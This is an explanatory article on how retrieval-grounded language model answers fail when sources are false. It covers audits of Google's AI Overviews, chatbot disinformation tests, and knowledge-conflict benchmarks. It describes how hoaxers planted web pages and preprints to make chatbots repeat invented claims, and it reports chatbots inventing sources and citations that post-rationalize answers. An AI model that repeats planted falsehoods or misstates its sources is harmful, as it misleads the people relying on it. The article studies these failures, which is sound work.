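# Trusting language model answers when their sources may be wrong

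## What a grounded answer is, and why support differs from truth

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people now use it to answer questions. A *grounded answer* is one that the model writes after being given other text to draw on, such as web pages found by a search, a company's documents or a set of research papers. It usually cites that text. The summaries at the top of Google's search results are grounded answers, and so are the replies of chatbots that search the web first. An answer is called grounded even if the text it draws on is wrong, so a reader has to consider separately whether the cited page supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

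### Answering closed-book

The question "In what year did Bob Marley's house in Kingston, Jamaica, become a museum?" has a short, settled answer, 1986. In *closed-book* answering, a model gets no retrieved text and has to produce the year from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Papers call the information stored there parametric knowledge, or the model's own knowledge. It includes nothing later than the training text, so it cannot include a museum that opened last month. When the training text contained little about a subject, the model tends to produce a plausible year anyway.

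Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these inventions arise because training and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If the test also deducts nine points for each wrong answer, a guess that has a chance c of being right earns c − 9(1 − c) points on average, which is above zero only when c exceeds 90%. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) discuss a scoring rule of this kind in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions.

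SimpleQA, which comes up again below, is much harder than its name suggests, because its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 38% correctly without consulting sources, got 61% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Later models do far better. In Google's own test, 28% of Gemini 3's answers without search were incorrect, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald.

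### What retrieval adds

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG: fetch documents relevant to the question and place them in the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They wanted a system that invented less and whose knowledge people could inspect and revise. They kept a 2018 copy of Wikipedia outside the model, in 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and the system picked the handful of passages (five or ten in training) whose numbers best matched. It then joined each passage to the question, and a language model worked out possible answers from each pair. To combine them, the system used roughly this sum over the passages:

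p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. The first factor after the sum sign measures how well the passage matches the question, and the second is the probability that the model gives that answer when it has the passage. Suppose the search finds two pages on the Marley museum. One gives the false year, 1987, and gets a weight of 0.7, while the other gives 1986 and gets 0.3. If the model gives the year on its page with probability 0.9 and the other year with probability 0.1, then the probability of 1987 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The false year is more likely because its page matched the question better. Training raises the weight of passages that lead to correct answers, but no term in the formula represents whether a page is true.

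Most current systems drop the explicit sum but otherwise follow the same sequence. They use the question to search for passages and put all of them into one prompt. The model then writes a single answer and attaches citations to its claims.

Retrieval helps models answer correctly. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the system of Lewis and colleagues got 44.5% right, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in their comparison, which was many times larger. They also asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia copy from one date or the other. It got about 70% right when the copy matched the date of the leaders, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2016 copy. The test showed that an operator could update the system without retraining it, but also how closely its answers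 followed whatever text it had. Lewis and colleagues warned that probably no outside source of knowledge will ever be "entirely factual".

Retrieval can also make answers worse. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared GPT-3's answers with and without retrieved text. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The top document contained the right answer for 88% of the questions in the first group but only 14% in the second. Both the model and the search were weak by present standards, so the percentages are out of date, but the study still shows that a poor search result can make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own.

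### Three places where a grounded answer can fail

A grounded answer is right because of its source only if the search finds a true source, the model reads it correctly, and the answer reports what the source contains. The answer to the Marley question can go wrong at each of these steps.

The real failure of Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, began with its sources. It gave 1987 as the year of the opening and linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't give the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Jamaica's Daily Gleaner had reported the opening the day after it happened, on 11 May 1986, but the overview did not link to it. These pages were only poor sources, but a source can also be plainly false, by accident or design.

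Now suppose the search had found a good page, which stated that Marley died in 1981 and that the museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death. The reader has to add five to 1981 to get the opening year, 1986. A model that answers 1981 has found the right page but misread it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar real case. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River, although the page put the Little River to the west.

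Or the model might read the page correctly but report it wrongly. It might give 1987 from its own knowledge instead of the year on the page, or give 1986 correctly and add an admission price that appears on no page it retrieved. An answer can also be partly right. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* notes that Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. An outsider sees only the page and the answer, and often cannot tell whether the model misread the page or misreported it. Either error could explain why Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

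Small chances of failure add up along such a chain. If each of the three steps held 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold 91% of the time. But an answer can still be right when a step fails. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, since the model could use its own knowledge or work out the answer from clues.

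### Supported and correct

That last finding separates support from correctness, which people often confuse. A claim is *supported* if the cited text backs it and *correct* if it is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simple test for support: a claim s is attributable to a piece of text P if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, even though the passage never states his age. If the passage gave his birth year as 1933, the claim that he was 35 would pass equally well. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of the test and to other measures.

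Since either property can hold without the other, there are four combinations.

| Combination | Year on the cited page | Year in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 1986 | 1986 |
| Correct but unsupported | none | 1986 |
| Incorrect but supported | 1987 | 1987 |
| Incorrect and unsupported | 1986 | 1987 |

A reader who opens the cited page will catch the error in the bottom row. In the row above it, the same check makes the error more convincing, because the page agrees with the false answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can accurately cite a document that contains false information.

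Even in the top row, the model may have produced 1986 from its own knowledge and then looked for a page that mentions the year. The citation is then accurate, but the page had no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations showed it. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used the page, so a supported claim is weak evidence that the model relied on the source.

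### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

The best-known attempt to measure both truth and support is a test of Google's AI Overviews, which reach more than two billion people. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that makes software to check language model output, to run the test. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method. A program typed SimpleQA questions into Google, took a screenshot of each overview and converted it to text. It then downloaded the exact passages cited. GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages backed each claim. People checked a small sample of these verdicts by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives from Oumi's model and about 3% false negatives.

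The newspaper reported that the overviews were 85% accurate in October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% accurate in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers overviews for 1,609 queries. Of these, 630 (39%) were correct with every claim supported, 842 (52%) were correct with at least one unsupported claim, and the remaining 9% were incorrect.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on everything in the overview. An overview that gives 1986, cites a page with that date and adds an unsupported remark about the garden therefore counts toward the 52%, even though the remark may well be true. Length also affects the figure. The overviews made about three claims each, and 67% of all claims had support, so if supported claims were spread at random, only about 30% of overviews would be fully supported.

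For the incorrect overviews, Webb gives a split only by claim. These overviews contained about 8% of the 4,876 claims in the audit, and the cited pages supported half of those claims, or roughly 200. Accurate citations are therefore common in wrong answers. But a supported claim in a wrong overview could be a true side remark, such as that the museum is in Kingston, so the split does not mean that half of the wrong answers came from false pages. The most useful figure would be how often the cited pages supported the wrong claim itself, which Webb does not give.

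News coverage emphasized a decline in support between the two Gemini versions, reporting that the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. That comparison deserves less weight than it got because, in Webb's account, it rests on 158 queries and the percentages are shares of all the overviews in that group, including the incorrect ones. Support declined whichever way the percentages are defined.

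A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because its test set, SimpleQA, contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Both complaints have some merit. Wei and colleagues themselves put SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,609 queries would be faulty, and if each had caused a correct overview to be marked wrong, about a third of the overviews marked incorrect would have been correct. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up version, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, questions with conflicting sources and 119 near-identical questions about the founding of Colombian towns. They kept 1,000 of the 4,326 questions.

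Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other, and asked whether anyone should fault it for not testing Google's product on Google's data. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the changes made to the questions partly offset each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues resolved the conflicts and corrected the numeric answers. To keep the test hard, they then removed questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6. These scores also come from models without search, so they don't show how an overview would do on the cleaner questions.

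Oumi has an interest here as well, because it sells a platform for building checkers like the one it used, and Webb's post advertises that platform. A more serious limit, which Webb admits, is that nobody outside Google knows what text the model receives. HallOumi++ saw only the passages that the links pointed to, so a claim based on another paragraph of the same page would count as unsupported. The audit also doesn't cover searches where Google showed no overview. Google says it shows overviews only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with an ordinary list of links.

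An independent audit suggests that the measured rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on the choice of questions and the strictness of the check. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches, about half of which concerned sport, and compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages. They found 11% unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, contradicted one another on 1.4% and did not mention 7.0%. The audit's method inflated the total somewhat, because it skipped social media pages and some live weather figures changed before the crawler fetched the pages. If the skipped social media pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim, partly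 because they made about thirteen claims each.

Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited sites, using ratings by experts and the public, but did not measure whether the claims were true. They found almost no relation between a site's credibility and how accurately the overview reported the site's text (a correlation of about 0.045). Using more credible pages would therefore not make the model report them more accurately, and a model that accurately reports a false page would still repeat its false claims.

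### Confidence and reliance

An answer also carries some degree of confidence, whether as a percentage or in its wording. A model is well *calibrated* when that confidence matches how often it is right. For example, Wei and colleagues say that 75% of the answers to which a model assigns 75% confidence should be correct. The models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. The confidence of a grounded answer should reflect both how likely the page is to be right and how likely the model is to have read it correctly, because a model can be highly confident about what a page contains when the page is wrong.

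*Reliance* is what a person then does with the answer. Researchers can observe it directly, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance by recording a person's answer, showing them the AI's, and checking whether they switch. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also defines them. A visitor who remembered that the Marley museum opened in 1986 but changed to 1987 after reading Google's overview would have over-relied on it. A visitor who believed it was 1987 and kept that answer after seeing a correct overview would have under-relied.

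## How false information reaches the sources a model reads

### Why a search finds false pages

The search in Lewis and colleagues' system scored passages only by how well they matched the question. Commercial search engines also use signals such as how many other sites link to a page, but these reflect a site's popularity or reputation, not whether a particular sentence is true. A false page can even match better than a true one, because someone who wants to mislead can put the exact words of the question in the title. Sometimes no true page exists to compete with it. For example, almost nobody publishes a page saying that a made-up contest never took place.

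A new false page matters little for common questions. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain gives the example of Plato's main ideas. Countless sources cover them and agree with one another. If a system puts ten pages in the prompt, a new false page about Plato would have to outrank established ones to get in, and the other nine would then contradict it. On a question that almost nobody has asked before, a false page might be the only one the search finds, so it has to be relevant but not popular or convincing.

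Questions about very recent events carry the same risk, since a rumor can spread before reporters have checked it. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, who studies online political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

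### Kinds of flawed source

Some pages are wrong through what looks like an honest mistake. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Josh Bersin, a workplace analyst, titled his blog post about the study *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), which counts every answer with a significant issue as wrong. A model that retrieved the post and repeated its title would have a source for the 45% figure, even though the study found major factual errors in less than half that share of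 answers.

Other pages were accurate when they were published but are now out of date. When an assessor in the same study asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. The source was a BBC article from 2006. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* reports that some time after Pope Leo's election, the assistants still named Francis as pope, and that Copilot did so in an answer that also mentioned Francis's death. That mistake could have come from old pages or from the model's training.

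Journals retract papers, but copies may survive elsewhere without the retraction notice. In August 2025, the journal *Medicine* retracted a report about a man who supposedly had his heart in his abdomen but no symptoms. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that critics believed its authors had taken the images from a satirical 2015 paper about a condition with the same name. A system that finds an unmarked copy can't tell from it that the journal retracted the report.

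People also publish false pages on purpose. The best-known case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites that put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, thinks the network exists mainly to influence chatbots, not to win readers. Euronews (2025) describes a NewsGuard audit in which six chatbots repeated a fabricated report about a Moldovan politician, and several of them linked to Pravda sites. Blocking the sites helps only partly. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

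Companies also plant pages, usually to sell something. Germain found AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, and about firms that sell gold for retirement accounts, that came straight from press releases. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI tool to falsely describe its products as free from side effects.

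AI systems now write some of the pages that other AI systems read, so one system's error can become another's source. In June 2025 a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. The automated accounts of Perplexity and Grok on the social network X, which people use to check claims, also confirmed it, and Perplexity's post referred to "multiple credible reports". A later search can return such a post, and a model may treat it as a separate report although it only repeats the rumor.

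A 2024 audit by NewsGuard seems to show a similar loop on a larger scale, though it involved deliberate propaganda that AI wrote up, not mistakes that one AI system made and another picked up. NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites that use AI to produce their articles. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated the falsehood outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. NewsGuard remarked that the chatbots' own technology had probably helped to create the stories.

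Hoaxes are the easiest kind of flawed source to study because their creators know exactly what they posted and when. This section follows two recent hoaxes from start to finish.

### The hot-dog ranking

Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimization (getting pages to rank highly in search results), told Germain that a single blog post could change the answers of ChatGPT and Google. Germain tried it in February 2026. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. Below himself he listed some real reporters, who had agreed to it, and some invented ones. According to Gizmodo, the whole effort took about 20 minutes.

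Within 24 hours Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the ranking nearly word for word, and ChatGPT repeated it too. Anthropic's Claude did not, but Gizmodo allows that Claude may not have picked up the page yet, so this isn't clear evidence that Claude is better at detecting false information. The trick worked so quickly because Germain's page had no competition on a subject for which Google's search trend data show a flat line.

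A false claim can be hard to displace with a later one. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked her first after a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she tried to fool kept naming Germain. He thinks his claim survived because other pages had repeated it by then, including blogs and the BBC article in which he explained that it was false.

The companies did react, but they probably fixed only the hot-dog claim. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google's overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's post. But Germain had also written an article about invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for that subject during their interview,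 the AI Overview presented the officers as real, including one who supposedly directs traffic in Miami while spinning three hoops.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text travels from the web into a language model. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, with symptoms of soreness, itching and pink eyelids. They published two blog posts about it on Medium and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, described an analysis of millions of images of people who had spent time in blue light. *Bixonimania* (2024) described a randomized trial in which half of the fifty participants received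 twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks.

The team made sure that anyone who read the papers would see they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Neither his university nor its city exists. Osmanovic Thunström lists further clues in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. According to the methods section, the entire paper is made up and its fifty participants do not exist. The authors thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and name the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation among their funders.

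Most of these clues are in places that a hurried reader skips. The second preprint's abstract begins like that of any small trial. It gives the wavelength of its blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is the range from green to red, but few people would notice. A retrieval system can also miss the clues, since it often fetches short passages instead of whole papers. A passage describing the symptoms of bixonimania matches a question about them far better than the sentence in the methods section stating that the study never happened, so the model may never receive the warning.

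In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania, an invented disease, as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, adds that some answers responded to the disease's name and others to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. The difference matters for judging the danger because nobody outside the team had used the word, so a search for it could find only false pages. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

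She attributes the result mainly to training. Models learn from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that would have included her posts. That may explain some of the later answers, but it is a poor explanation for Copilot's, which came within weeks of the first blog post in March 2024, too soon for any company to have collected the text and trained a model on it. Copilot searches the web, so it probably found the posts that way.

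The preprints also fooled people. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. It cited one of the preprints and, by Osmanovic Thunström's account, named bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she reports no comparison of their answers before and after the citation.

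The journal took sixteen months to retract the paper. Its *Retraction* (2026), dated 30 March, attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and notes that the authors disagree. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment and almost two years after the team posted the preprint.

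### How often chatbots repeat false claims

Both hoaxes show that a false page can reach a model, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to ask several systems many questions and count the cases where it does.

In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested how AI tools answer questions about false stories. They published the results at the end of August. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that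 three of the engines showed above the links.

NPR counted an answer as a success only if it rejected the false story at the start, analyzed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots' answers met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question. NPR did not count as a success Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

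To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR looked only at complete failures. An AI answer failed completely if it never challenged the story, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the search engines, and the AI summaries did worse. A search page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the story uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. This generous standard for the search engines makes the chatbots' lead more convincing.

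Google's summaries rebutted most of the stories, Bing's failed to rebut most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing's result needs some caution because its summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Microsoft replied that it bases its AI answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. The questions NPR reported to Microsoft as failures no longer produce a summary.

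NPR also checked which sites the answers cited. For the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them. Claude's failed answers cited such sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled Claude, but questions with few reliable pages would also tend to produce both more bad citations and more failures.

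*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, October 2025) examines the sites that four assistants cited when asked about 100 claims from fact-checkers' work. The claims cover health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters, with 20 on each topic. The researchers put each claim to each assistant in six ways with web search on. In three they posed as a skeptic who wanted to check the claim, and in three as a believer who wanted to confirm it. They then looked up the cited sites in a database of credibility ratings. The table gives the results for sites with low ratings and for disinformation sites.

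| Assistant | Sources cited per chat | Share of rated sources with low credibility | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 1.1% | 4% |

The two middle columns show why the last column is so much higher than the share of bad sources would suggest. An assistant that cites 20 pages has 20 chances to cite a bad one, so about one chat in seven contained a disinformation site even though only about one rated source in fifty had low credibility. The war in Ukraine was among the worst topics. Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sites on that topic across the four assistants, about three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as those of the Pravda network. When GPT-5 used its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering,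 its share of low-credibility sources fell to 0.4%.

These figures measure exposure to unreliable sources rather than errors in the answers, since an assistant may cite a Pravda page to rebut it. About 89% of the chats with GPT-4o and GPT-5 also cited at least one fact-checking site. On the other hand, Vykopal and colleagues left out sites that had no rating, so their count would probably miss a personal website like Germain's.

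In a test published in August 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. In five months from February, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Many of the errors had little to do with retrieved text. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight that most of the models treated as real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files, and that the test did not use the version of ChatGPT that most people see.

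The second round of questions in Full Fact's test shows what happens when a reliable page appears. Once the debunking articles were online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair image corrected itself, and some models cited Full Fact's own articles in their corrected answers to other questions. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of the Earth as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so most of the debunking articles were probably already online for Gemini to use.

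Earlier results were worse than NPR's. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which leading chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's regular audit had doubled in a year. The Decoder reported that it rose from 18% to 35%, while the chatbots gained web search and stopped refusing to answer. NPR used different stories and a different scoring rule, so its better result in 2026 does not prove that chatbots have improved. NPR also tested only the six most popular chatbots in the United States. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time.

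The single cases and the audits conflict less than they seem to. Germain and Osmanovic Thunström chose subjects on which no true information existed, so almost any system that trusted its search results would fail. The audits used claims prominent enough for fact-checkers to have noticed, and a search could find reliable information on most of them. The bixonimania case therefore doesn't show that chatbots usually accept false medical claims, nor does NPR's test show that they would have recognized bixonimania as fake. The audits also don't show how often ordinary users encounter false sources. Google reasonably calls NPR's questions rare, since few people ask, for example, who bombed a monastery.

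People more often ask which clinic, lawyer or retirement account to choose, and none of the three tests included such questions. Germain recalls a study in which people asked ChatGPT for the best of something, and in about 44% of cases it cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Hardly anyone publishes a correction when a clinic ranks itself, whereas fact-checkers eventually address a false story about a monastery.

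## How a model chooses between its own knowledge and a retrieved text

The models that repeated the hot-dog ranking and the bixonimania story had no knowledge that contradicted them, because the contest and the disease were made up. On many other questions, a model can answer correctly without retrieved text, but a search then returns a page with a wrong answer. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict* and study it by creating examples on purpose.

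### Testing a knowledge conflict

A question about the Marley museum illustrates the procedure. A researcher first asks the model when the museum opened, without giving it a passage. If the model answers 1986, the researcher includes the question in the test. The researcher then changes every 1986 to 1987 in a passage about the museum, puts the altered passage in the prompt and asks again. The model may keep 1986, adopt 1987, give some other year or abstain.

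An *override* is a switch from a correct answer to the false one in the text. The override rate is the share of known answers that the model gives up in this way:

override rate = (known answers replaced by the false answer in the text) ÷ (all known answers)

If a model answers 200 questions correctly closed-book, meaning without a retrieved text, and switches to the false answer planted in a text on 80 of them, its override rate is 40%. The closed-book test is needed to exclude questions the model couldn't already answer, because repeating a false text on those doesn't involve giving up a correct answer.

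A model that ignored every document would have an override rate of zero, but it would gain nothing from retrieval. A good test therefore also takes questions that the model gets wrong without documents, supplies a true passage, and counts how often the model corrects its answer. Published override rates are hard to compare because some researchers count only switches to the planted answer, while others count every time the model gives up a correct answer, including when it then declines to answer.

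### ClashEval and the models of 2024

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether six models of that year kept a correct answer when the retrieved text was wrong, and gave up a wrong answer when the text was correct. They used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from drug reference pages, news articles, Olympic records and Wikipedia, then altered the answer in each source text by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They gave names and places a slight, a significant and a comical change, turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

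| Model | Kept its correct answer against false text | Adopted the false text | Took true text over its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

The middle column is the override rate. The first two columns fall short of 100% because models sometimes gave an answer that was neither their own nor the text's. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true text equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false text about twice as often. A model can therefore resist false text better without accepting true text less often.

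The choice depended partly on how certain the model was. Wu and colleagues measured certainty by the probability a model gave to the words of its closed-book answer, which was available for three of the six models. For every ten percentage points of added probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the text, depending on the subject. This effect is modest, since a model that is almost certain of its answer would follow the text only 5 to 23 points less often than one that gives its answer a 50% probability.

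Whether GPT-4o kept its own answer or adopted the retrieved one also depended on how implausible the false value was. Asked without a source for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in agitated adults, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. The original reference page gave 30 mg. When an altered page gave 300 mg, an error a nurse would also have noticed, GPT-4o stayed with 20 mg. When the page gave 45 mg, an error a nurse might have missed, GPT-4o answered 45 mg.

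The wording of a false passage may matter as much as the false answer it gives. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier experiments that seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names inside existing passages and found that models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that the results differ because a passage with a swapped name still describes the original person, which gives the model a clue that something is wrong. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used models from several years apart, and Jeripity Venkata did not test the explanation directly.

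### Newer models

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gives the clearest override rates for later models. It tests five models on 1,827 questions about news events between January 2020 and April 2024, a period that all five models' training covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage and a false one of similar length, both in the style of a news report. One question asked whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage named Julian Castro.

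Lai and Huang gave the models the same false passages with different instructions. In the neutral instruction, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, said the passage might be incorrect, and asked for the answer the model believed. In the checking instruction, they told it to first verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use the passage "as the primary basis for your decision". In the warning instruction, they told it that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that its own knowledge took precedence. The table gives the override rate for each instruction.

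| Model | Neutral | Checking | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 22% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 70% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 89% | 54% |

In FutureBench, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, gave up a third of its correct answers under the neutral instruction. That is about half of GPT-4o's rate in ClashEval, but the difference does not measure progress because the tests differed. FutureBench was harder in that its false passages were more coherent, but easier in that the neutral instruction included a warning that the passage might be wrong.

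Surprisingly, asking a model to verify the passage more than doubled GPT-5.1's override rate and nearly quadrupled o4-mini's. Lai and Huang attribute this to the instruction's clause that makes the passage primary. On 902 questions about more recent events, when they told the models to prefer the passage without checking it, all five adopted the false answer about 97% of the time. The checking instruction lowered that rate in every model.

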